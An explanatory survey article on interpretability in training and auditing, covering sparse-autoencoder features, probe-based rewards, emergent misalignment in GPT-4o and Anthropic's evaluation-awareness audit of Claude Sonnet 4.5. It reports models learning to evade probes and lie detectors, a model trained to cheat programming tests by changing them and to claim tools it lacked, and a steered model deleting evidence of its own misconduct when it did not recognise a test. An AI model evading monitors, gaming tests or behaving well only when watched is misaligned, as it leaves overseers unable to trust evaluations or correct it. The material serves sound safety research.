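The second fault is endless repetition, in which a model writes the same content over and over until it reaches its output limit. To find the features involved, the Qwen team collected answers in which this had happened spontaneously. For each repeated token, it compared feature activity at the token's first and last appearances, which removes differences that come only from the word's meaning. The activity of a few features rose sharply when the repetition began and stayed high, but remained near zero in normal answers.

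In steering experiments on Qwen3-8B, suppressing these features on prompts that tended to produce loops reduced repetition, and amplifying them on other prompts caused it.

Harmless repetition used the same features as harmful repetition, though the team had expected it to use different ones. These features were strongly active when the model repeated a user's instruction on request and when it copied the options of a multiple-choice question. A loss term like SASFT's could therefore make the model worse at quoting or copying. For language switching, the training text shows where a language's feature should be low, since a Thai answer normally needs no Chinese. The developers had no equally simple rule for telling a useful copy from the start of a loop.

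### One steered bad answer per group

The team first tried to use steering to produce better answers for RL. This failed because strengthening a feature could not make the model solve problems that need several exact steps of reasoning. Steering also made the text less fluent, and a model trained on these answers could learn the same defects.

For bad answers, neither problem matters. Steering can easily cause repetition, and poor fluency does no harm in an answer that the model learns to avoid. The team added such answers to DAPO, an RL method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. *Qwen-Scope* describes the following procedure:

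1. For each prompt, the current model writes G − 1 answers in the normal way.
2. The model writes one more answer while the developers add the repetition feature's direction to its residual stream at every token.
3. The usual reward function scores all G answers.
4. The training algorithm computes how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group.
5. It updates the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

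A small example shows what the steered answer contributes. In the standard form of this method, an answer with reward rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If eight normal answers all receive a reward of 1, the model learns nothing from the group. If a steered, repetitive answer replaces one of them and receives 0, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The seven good answers then each have an advantage of 0.38, and the repetitive one has an advantage of −2.65. Without steering, if one answer in 1,000 were repetitive, only about one group in 125 would contain such an answer.

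In the example, the steered answer also changes the advantages of the good answers, so training now reinforces all seven of them. Some of the effect on the model may come from this extra signal and have little to do with repetition. The standard method also assumes that answers are sampled from the model in training, but the steered answer is not a true sample, and the team's algorithm does not correct for this.

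### The effect on repetition and other abilities

The Qwen team tested the procedure on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, measuring the share of looping answers on about 10,000 held-out prompts. In all three models, steered training reduced this share sharply early on and brought it to a very low level. Ordinary RL reduced it only slightly. The team reports these rates only as curves, without exact values.

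The benchmark results were mixed. The table gives the score after steered RL minus the score after ordinary RL, in points, calculated from the scores in *Qwen-Scope*.

| Model | MMLU | Flores | HellaSwag | LogiQA | IFEval | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.16 | +1.62 | +0.94 | −1.24 | +0.32 | +5.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.15 | +0.42 | +1.12 | 0.00 | −1.46 | +1.44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.80 | −0.03 | −0.32 | +0.37 | −1.04 | +4.76 |

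The largest gains were on the maths problems in MGSM, possibly because fewer answers got stuck in loops before reaching a result, though the team did not test this. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, all three models scored 0.7 to 2.1 points lower after steered RL than before any RL. Ordinary RL also lowered this score in the two smaller models.

The experiment shows that adding bad answers works better than leaving them out, but it doesn't show that the developers needed an SAE to make them. They could have written a program that copies a sentence many times, asked the model to repeat itself, or used the genuine loops they had already collected to find the features. One possible advantage of steering is that it produces a loop in the model's own style for every prompt. To find out whether this matters, they would need to train the same model with the same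 number of bad answers made without an SAE.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

SASFT and the steered answers both teach a model to avoid something it already does. Casademunt, Juang and co-workers (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning to influence what a model learns from its fine-tuning examples. A model can often generalise from these examples in more than one way. For example, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour may learn only that behaviour, or may start to behave badly in general.

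The method removes the directions of unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. If d̂ is such a direction with length 1, ablation changes an activation h to

h′ = h − (d̂·h)·d̂.

The result has no component along d̂, whatever the weights before that point. The model therefore can't lower its training loss by using this direction more, and has to fit the examples in some other way. The directions can come from a sparse dictionary or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most and needs no SAE. A dictionary is worth the extra effort here only if its directions isolate the unwanted concept better than PCA's do.

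In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, expects the approach to work best when the examples allow another good solution, because training tends to produce the solution that is easiest to learn. The ablation then only has to make the unwanted lesson harder to learn than the alternative. If the unwanted concept is the only way to do well, training will push the model to get around the ablation, for example by rebuilding the concept in another direction. Nanda is cautious about the paper's own results, writing that the approach "seems to somewhat work".

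### Internal signals as rewards

An internal signal can also replace an expensive judge in RL. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire did this to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. They call their signals features, but these are the outputs of probes trained on labelled examples, not entries in a sparse dictionary. The probes use attention to combine information from many tokens, so they are more complex than linear probes. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, describe a wider shift by the company away from SAEs.

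The researchers asked the model to write long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web search, and the researchers used its labels to train the probes. One probe finds each claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that it is false. When this probability is high, the model receives the claim again in a separate context and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has succeeded, and their output becomes the reward. The model must also write legibly and stay on topic to receive the full reward.

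The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training made the model's ordinary answers only 10% less likely to contain them. A further 35 points came from placing retractions and corrections in the text while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims afterwards. The remaining 13 points came from false claims that the model successfully retracted or corrected. The 58% reduction also depends on sampling 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to choose one. Without any RL, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims when it used the same monitor and placed its corrections in the text.

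The main advantage of the probes is cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also worked better than asking Gemma to score its own corrections. When the system chose from 256 responses to each claim, the success rate was nearly 15 points higher with the probes. Prasad and colleagues did not compare the probes with sparse features.

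The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't reduced errors just by saying less. Its benchmark scores changed little, except for a 2-point drop on MMLU. The same Gemini system supplied the labels and graded the final answers, although the researchers also checked many of its decisions by hand.

### Could training teach a model to hide?

Developers also use internal signals to monitor models, and training on a signal may make it less useful for this. Steven Byrnes quotes two versions of this concern in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need these tools to find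 out when a model is misbehaving.

Critics of Nanda's post add that a detector can provide independent evidence only if developers keep it out of training. If they train against signs of deception and the signs disappear, the model may have become honest or changed how it represents deception. One commenter cites OpenAI's finding that training against bad thoughts in a model's written reasoning can lead the model to conceal them. In the February 2026 forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability*, users asked whether Goodfire was managing this risk properly.

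Nanda replies that developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and that only experiments can settle whether internal measures are worse. He says that if a probe's score is part of the loss, training can calculate exactly how to change the activations to defeat the probe, whereas using the score only as a reward in RL gives the model less precise information about how to do so. He worries most about retraining the probe repeatedly during a run, because this could teach the model to avoid any representation that probes can read. If the probe stays fixed, developers may be able to train a new one that works afterwards. One commenter disagrees about RL, suggesting that evasion learned there might generalize to more probes than evasion learned with a single probe in the loss.

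Goodfire tried to reduce the risk by running the reward probes on a fixed copy of the original model, which reads the trained model's output. This prevents the trained model from raising its reward by changing its own activations, but it can still do so by finding wording that misleads the probe. Byrnes, whose defence of such training is more conditional, describes a similar weakness in which RL will reinforce an evasive strategy if the system stumbles on it.

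The results give some evidence against evasion in this case. Gemini's grades improved along with the reward, which would be unlikely if the model had only learned to mislead the probes. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections when they were run on the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. But the run lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could change the result.

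*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. In one example examined in an appendix, the detector's output depended strongly on whether a response was true, but also partly on irrelevant cues, and the researchers were able to write a response by hand that exploited those cues. A model in RL could find such a response by trial and error.

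The objection applies differently to the two Qwen methods. SASFT includes the feature's reading directly in the loss, so the model could in principle learn to represent Chinese in a way that the dictionary misses. However, the independent script check shows that the switches became rarer, so this can't explain the whole result. Developers could also check whether the Chinese feature still rises before the remaining switches. In the repetition experiment, the reward depends on the answer, not the feature, so hiding the feature from the dictionary would not increase the reward.

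Losing a detector for unwanted Chinese text would do little harm, because anyone can see the text in the output. The Qwen team also suggests using its dictionaries to look for hidden objectives and deception, which is harder to see. Developers who want to do this would need to keep some features or probes out of training, then use models with a known fault to test whether those features or probes still detect it after training.

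## OpenAI's search for the cause of misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that seem unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 6,000 programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Its cause is hard to trace because a developer who searches the training data for malicious answers would find only insecure code.

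In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to look for the cause. They first showed that the misbehaviour isn't specific to code. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers, asked every copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a language model grade the replies. The misalignment score is the percentage of replies that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. The score rose in every copy trained on wrong answers, but not in those trained on correct ones. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025),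 gives the example of a copy trained on wrong car advice that suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used RL to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model can't have copied a malicious manner from the wording of example answers. The researchers suspected that the model had already learned this manner in pretraining and that fine-tuning only strengthened it.

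### From 2.1 million features to ten

To test this idea, the researchers trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model, so that its features would come from pretraining. The SAE was trained on the middle layer's residual stream and has 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active for any one token. Without changing the SAE, they applied the contrastive method to two models instead of two sets of text, measuring how much each feature's average activity on the 44 test questions changed after fine-tuning. They averaged these changes over nine fine-tuned models and numbered the features by rank, starting with the largest increase as feature 1.

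Because such a ranking doesn't show which features cause misalignment, Wang and colleagues steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. They kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each, choosing the highest at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. This left ten features. Subtracting them also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest was feature 10, and none of the nine features with larger increases made the final list, although one ranked as low as 573 did.

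### The toxic persona feature

In ordinary text, feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It responds especially to jailbreaks that give the model a new character without rules. Its highest activity on a prompt distinguished jailbreaks of this kind from others with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its direction promotes words such as "killing" and "executions", and steering with it makes the model talk like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona feature.

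Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

Wang and colleagues explain the fault as a side effect of fitting the training data. A model learns many personas in pretraining, and some of them would give bad advice. Strengthening such a persona makes the bad answers in the training set more probable, but it also strengthens the persona's other behaviour. To check this, they added the toxic persona direction to the original model without fine-tuning it. The model then predicted all the sets of wrong advice better and almost all the sets of correct advice worse. A developer could run this check on a dataset before training on it. Wang and colleagues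 did not compare it with asking a language model to look for wrong answers, which might work as well.

In the main experiment, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly because the researchers had picked the feature using many of the same models, so tests on other kinds of training data are more informative.

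### Warning signs at 5% bad data

One such test mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. The misalignment score rose above zero when 25% of the health answers were wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the score was still zero.

The feature therefore signalled bad data before the standard test detected any change in behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that the models trained with 5% bad data would have misbehaved later. A developer would also need to know how often the feature rises after harmless fine-tuning, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for a threshold chosen in advance. Other behavioural tests might also give an early warning. When Wang and colleagues ran a wider set on the code mixtures, the score for vulnerable code was the first to rise above its normal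 level.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of passing programming tests dishonestly, for instance by changing the tests. The model's misalignment score was 0%, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. More specific tests found that the cheating model was more likely to remove safety checks and to state answers that it could only have obtained with tools it didn't have. The feature's activity had indicated a real problem that the standard test missed. However, the feature did not cause all the misbehaviour it helped to detect, since the false claims about tools increased when the researchers steered with a separate deception feature but not when they steered with the toxic persona feature.

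In both tests, the researchers already knew which feature to watch. They also repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data, as a developer without the 44 questions would have to do. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd. Someone reading the top 100 labels would have seen all four, but might not have recognised them as important.

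### Repair with a few good examples

The misbehaviour was easy to reverse. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's score down to almost zero. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5% after 35 steps of four examples each.

This repair doesn't need a dictionary, but the feature gave some indication of how complete the repair was. After training on health advice, the toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original model. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, so the remaining activity may have reflected part of the fault that the training had not removed.

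Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust such quick recoveries are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover within 40 examples and then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model again, and they conclude that the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Their experiment used a different model and dataset, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's figure of 120 examples, but developers should match the length of good and bad answers before relying on such a figure.

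### Attribution of bad answers to features

Ranking features by their increase can miss the most important causes, because steering then tests only the features at the top of the list. It also requires a similar model without the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed a method that needs only the faulty model. They sample several answers to the same prompt and pair a bad one with a good one. For each answer, they estimate every feature's contribution by attribution, as described earlier, but measure its activity relative to the average:

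δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ) × ((h − μ)·dᵢ)

Here h is the activation at one token of the prompt, μ is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The score δᵢ estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along dᵢ were set to its average. The researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the good answer's average from the bad answer's.

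In the earlier example, h = (2, 1) and the third direction is (0.8, 0.6). If μ is (0, 0), the second factor is 2.2. Suppose moving the activation along this direction lowers the loss on the bad answer at a rate of 0.3 and raises the loss on the good answer at a rate of 0.1. The scores are then 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.66 for the bad answer and −0.1 × 2.2 = −0.22 for the good answer, a difference of 0.88. The feature gets a high score because it is active on the prompt and makes the bad answer more likely. A feature that is just as active but has no effect on the choice between the answers would get zero.

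The researchers tried the method on two faults and used steering to check the top 100 features. The first fault was emergent misalignment in a model trained on inaccurate health information, which they studied with 35 pairs of answers. The second was a model's tendency to sometimes endorse a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which they studied with 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could increase or reduce the fault than the top 100 by activation change, and the attribution group had a larger average effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect attribution's advantage to grow after broader fine-tuning, which changes many features unrelated to the fault.

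The same feature ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable endorsement. It is most active on heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. An extreme tone may lead a model both to recommend extreme acts and to agree too strongly with a user, but the researchers did not establish why the two faults share a feature.

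Attribution requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it is useful for explaining a fault that someone has already seen. The experiments compare two ways of choosing SAE features, but they don't show whether a direction calculated from the same pairs of answers without an SAE would work as well.

### Features that fine-tuning weakens

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many relate to giving explanations and advice. The feature with the largest drop is strongly active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Strengthening it in the misaligned models brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. The other features that reduced misalignment made the text less coherent.

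Suppressing these features in the original model usually caused little misalignment. They therefore seem to protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature causes it. A developer who examined only the features that became more active would have missed the most effective correction.

### Results on open models

Outside OpenAI, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used public dictionaries to study four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each model trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused only by the subject matter. They then read the labels of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, and chose about 30 per model to test by steering. The table gives their results, with the highest misalignment rate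 across the three fields in the last column.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Gemma 3's strongest feature closely resembles the toxic persona and responds to attempts to make the assistant "evil" or "uncensored". In all four models, a feature's rank by activation change did not predict how much misalignment it caused, which supports the case for attribution. Labels were more useful, and on the three models with a random comparison, features chosen by label caused misalignment in 2.2% to 4.6% of answers on average, compared with at most 0.2% for features chosen at random from the same lists. Still, four out of five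 features chosen by label failed. The features best at causing misalignment weren't always the best at removing it.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, which weakens the case for filtering them out of the pretraining data. A language model then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training Gemma 3 on these raised its misalignment rate to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Wang and colleagues also saw little misalignment after training on flawed human-written answers, once they excluded models that had become incoherent. These results suggest that wrong answers written by a language model need closer checking than wrong answers written by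 people.

### Persona vectors and other simpler methods

A developer can find a misalignment direction without an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and co-workers, who subtracted a model's mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned ones. Adding this vector made a normal model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in many different misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions from a model before anyone has misaligned it. This result doesn't depend on an SAE either, and it supports the idea that the personas come from earlier training.

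Persona vectors, introduced by Chen and co-workers, require even less preparation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a written description of a trait. It automatically produces activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their means. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait or steer the model. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), they can also use persona vectors to identify fine-tuning data that will give a model the trait.

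Persona vectors can therefore be used in much the same ways as the toxic persona feature, without training a dictionary of 2.1 million features. Their main limitation is that someone has to name the trait first. A developer might think of "evil", but probably not of sarcasm, heated political rhetoric or the loss of an ordinary advisory tone, all of which Wang and colleagues identified using the dictionary. They say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they report no measured comparison. It would be useful to test whether activation along a persona vector for "evil" also rises when 5% of the fine-tuning data is bad.

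Researchers can also look for the cause by reading the model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy persona" or a character from a well-known jailbreak. This points to the same explanation as the SAE, but the method works only for models that write out their reasoning.

Better behavioural tests could also reduce the feature's advantage. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a low overall misalignment rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours, and that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. For example, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures misalignment mainly by counting answers that contain unrequested code. OpenAI's grader treats unrelated code as off-topic, so a model could do badly on that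 paper's test and well on OpenAI's.

The persona explanation is still open to dispute. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct, instead of only moving the assistant towards a harmful one. It proposes repeating the fine-tuning while training the model to preserve its answers in other personas. If the assistant still became harmful, the damage would not be necessary for misalignment. The steering results show that strengthening one feature can produce misalignment, but they don't rule out this damage in fine-tuned models.

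### From research to production training

OpenAI proposes using such features as an early warning system during training and to predict the effects of a dataset. Its 2025 paper and posts do not report using the toxic persona feature while training a production model, or changing a dataset or release because of it. Other researchers have started to use features in fine-tuning itself. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a fixed SAE to block selected features to prevent emergent misalignment, an approach related to concept ablation fine-tuning.

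Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had a relatively easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it with a ready-made set of questions, and compared a model before and after a short, narrow round of training. A production training run lasts longer and teaches many things at once, so thousands of harmless features may change along with the harmful ones. A developer using features to inspect such a run would have to find a fault that nobody has described yet.

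## The pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic attempted a search of this kind before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, describes a "white-box" audit, which examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Anthropic believed this was the first such audit of a frontier model. Its researchers compared checkpoints to see what training had changed, without deciding in advance what to look for. They then concentrated on evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested.

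### Why test recognition makes safety scores hard to read

In Anthropic's main behavioural test, one Claude model plays the users and tools in several hundred scenarios, and another grades the tested model's responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better on misaligned behaviour than Claude Sonnet 4, the best earlier model. But it sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test or a trick, and remarks or refusals of this kind appeared in about 13% of transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an early checkpoint on its own scenarios and found unprompted remarks about testing in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's ability to recognise tests partly explained the low rates of deception it measured.

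The model rarely did anything harmful after remarking that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in real use than its scores suggest. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises 80 scenarios out of 100, it takes two harmful actions, a rate of 2%. A developer could discard every transcript that mentions a test, but this works only if the model always says when it recognises one. If it says so in only 50 of the 80 cases, the remaining 50 transcripts still give a rate of 4%, well below 10%.

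Anthropic first tried to make the tests more realistic. It had Claude Opus 4.1 check each message before the tested model received it and reject any with obviously unrealistic elements. This filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. These results were some evidence that recognising tests improved the scores, and obtaining them didn't require examining the model's internals. But the filter also changed the content of the scenarios, which could have affected behaviour in other ways.

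### Features that grew during post-training

To compare checkpoints, the researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The SAE worked about equally well on other checkpoints, judging by its reconstruction error and sparsity. As in OpenAI's study of GPT-4o, they then ranked the features by how much their average activity on the same text had grown, here between an early post-training checkpoint and the final model.

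They did this separately on eight datasets. Four contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave: "honeypots" written by a language model, and sets about blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. Two others contained tests for flattery and questions about the model's opinions. The last two, random pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions, were mainly controls.

Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most on the misalignment tests. The table gives the ranks of selected features. A dash means the feature was not in the top ten.

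| Feature label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Harmful "how to" requests | 5 | – | – | 2 |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The controls helped test whether these features had become more active everywhere. Feature activity hardly changed on pretraining documents. It changed a lot on chat questions, but mostly in features for chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human". The increased activity of the fakery features therefore depended on the kind of scenario.

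The honeypot results are the most informative because the researchers measured only the prompts, and the feature for fakery responded before the model had written anything. On the other three misalignment tests, they also included the model's responses. If a response contains "this appears to be a test", the feature could be reacting to that sentence, and we would learn no more from its growth than from counting such sentences. However, Anthropic had used scenarios very similar to the honeypots in training, so the model may have learned to recognise this style of prompt.

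Most entries in the top ten had no clear connection with testing. On the honeypots, these included features for word fragments, document formatting, JavaScript code, refusals and attempts to plant malicious instructions. The researchers had to pick out the relevant features and wrote several of the labels themselves. They already knew from transcripts that remarks about testing had become more common during training. The features therefore supported a suspicion that came from reading outputs, which makes this a weaker example of discovery than finding a fault nobody had noticed.

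Some of the features that became less active suggest a real improvement in behaviour. One responds to mystical and often harmful AI characters. Another responds to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs, and resembles the toxic persona feature OpenAI found in GPT-4o. The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among the changes, but they caution that this does not rule out deception.

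### Amplifying the difference between two models

The researchers also compared models through their outputs, using a method called logit diff amplification. A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The method exaggerates whatever changed between an earlier model and the one under study:

amplified logits = final logits + α · (final logits − earlier logits)

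Setting α = 0 gives the final model, and α = −1 gives the earlier one. Positive values go beyond the final model. Suppose that only two continuations are possible, and that the probability of calling a scenario a test rose from 5% in the earlier model to 20% in the final one. The odds rose from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. Setting α = 1 multiplies them by 4.75 again, which gives odds of about 1.19:1, or a probability of 54%. A developer can then see the tendency in a few samples instead of many.

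On the honeypots, amplification made the model mention testing more often and earlier in its responses. In one example, the ordinary model analysed the scenario without calling it a test, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure. Anthropic took this as a sign that the ordinary model might recognise some tests without saying so. This inference is tentative because the amplified outputs come from combining two models, and the combination behaves differently from both of them.

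Amplification, which needs no dictionary, pointed to the same change as the features did. It also showed a side effect that was not obvious from the features. The amplified model was blunter and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user by offering a "reality check". Anthropic suspects that further training against flattery could make the model rude.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Neither comparison shows whether recognising a test affects what the model does. To investigate this, the researchers steered the model against 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness:

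- Four were the features for fake content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety.
- Six were other SAE features, for concepts such as fantasy, illusion and living in a simulation. The researchers found some of them by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test.
- Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts and needed no SAE. One subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario."

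The researchers subtracted a multiple of one direction at every token. They scaled all the SAE features to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average length of the activations at that layer. They multiplied the contrasting-prompt directions by a shared coefficient but did not equalize their lengths. They chose the strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not badly damage the text. They used a weaker setting for long conversations and discarded garbled transcripts. The system card gives no figure for the strength and does not name the layer for the contrasting-prompt directions. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 two months later, it steered at the middle layer with a strength of 0.25 times the average activation length.

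As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the others, to check whether any disturbance of that size would make the model misbehave. The table gives the main results for scenarios presented in a single long prompt.

| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
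|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. The effect on misaligned actions was less consistent. With most directions the rate of these actions was zero or 1–5%, so the top figure is not typical. The ten random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to destroy evidence of its own misconduct and did not mention a test. With the direction for testing suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour without appearing in the text, but it is only one transcript.

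Small differences between steering directions mean little here, because a rate of 1% is a single response and another set of prompts might have produced none. Any change did come from the steering, since the researchers sampled without randomness.

An earlier checkpoint was more sensitive to this suppression than the final model. Suppressing almost any of the directions stopped it from mentioning tests at all, and sometimes raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above Claude Sonnet 4's. Training after that checkpoint therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

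The multi-turn experiment used 50 scenarios from the automated behavioural test, without the realism filter. Several directions increased misaligned behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. Two directions, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The contrast came from a pair of short prompts, yet it was about as useful for this experiment as the feature from a large dictionary. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or followed where a scenario led, and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. Its average score did not exceed that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any setting.

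### Predicting behaviour without steering

A direction's effect under steering may differ from its role in the model's ordinary operation, so the researchers checked whether natural variation in the four growing features predicted behaviour. They drew 1,000 responses, ten for each honeypot prompt. They used the earlier checkpoint because the final model produced too few responses that didn't mention testing. They sorted the responses into three groups: misaligned, well behaved with a mention of testing, and well behaved without one.

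The features were modestly better than chance at distinguishing responses that mentioned testing from those that didn't. Among responses that didn't mention it, they only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad. Both results were even weaker when the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, which excludes reactions to the model's own words. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but real part of the variation in behaviour.

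Anthropic calls this probing, but it used the features' activity directly instead of training a linear probe on the labelled responses. A trained probe might have predicted behaviour better, and would have shown whether the weak result is specific to these four features or applies to the model's activations as a whole. Probes for evaluation awareness are simple to build. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) averages a linear probe's readings over the prompt and compares the average with a threshold.

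### Does the good behaviour depend on recognising the test?

The case that evaluation awareness improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores has three steps:

1. The model represents being in a test.
2. Suppressing this representation changes its behaviour.
3. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on the representation.

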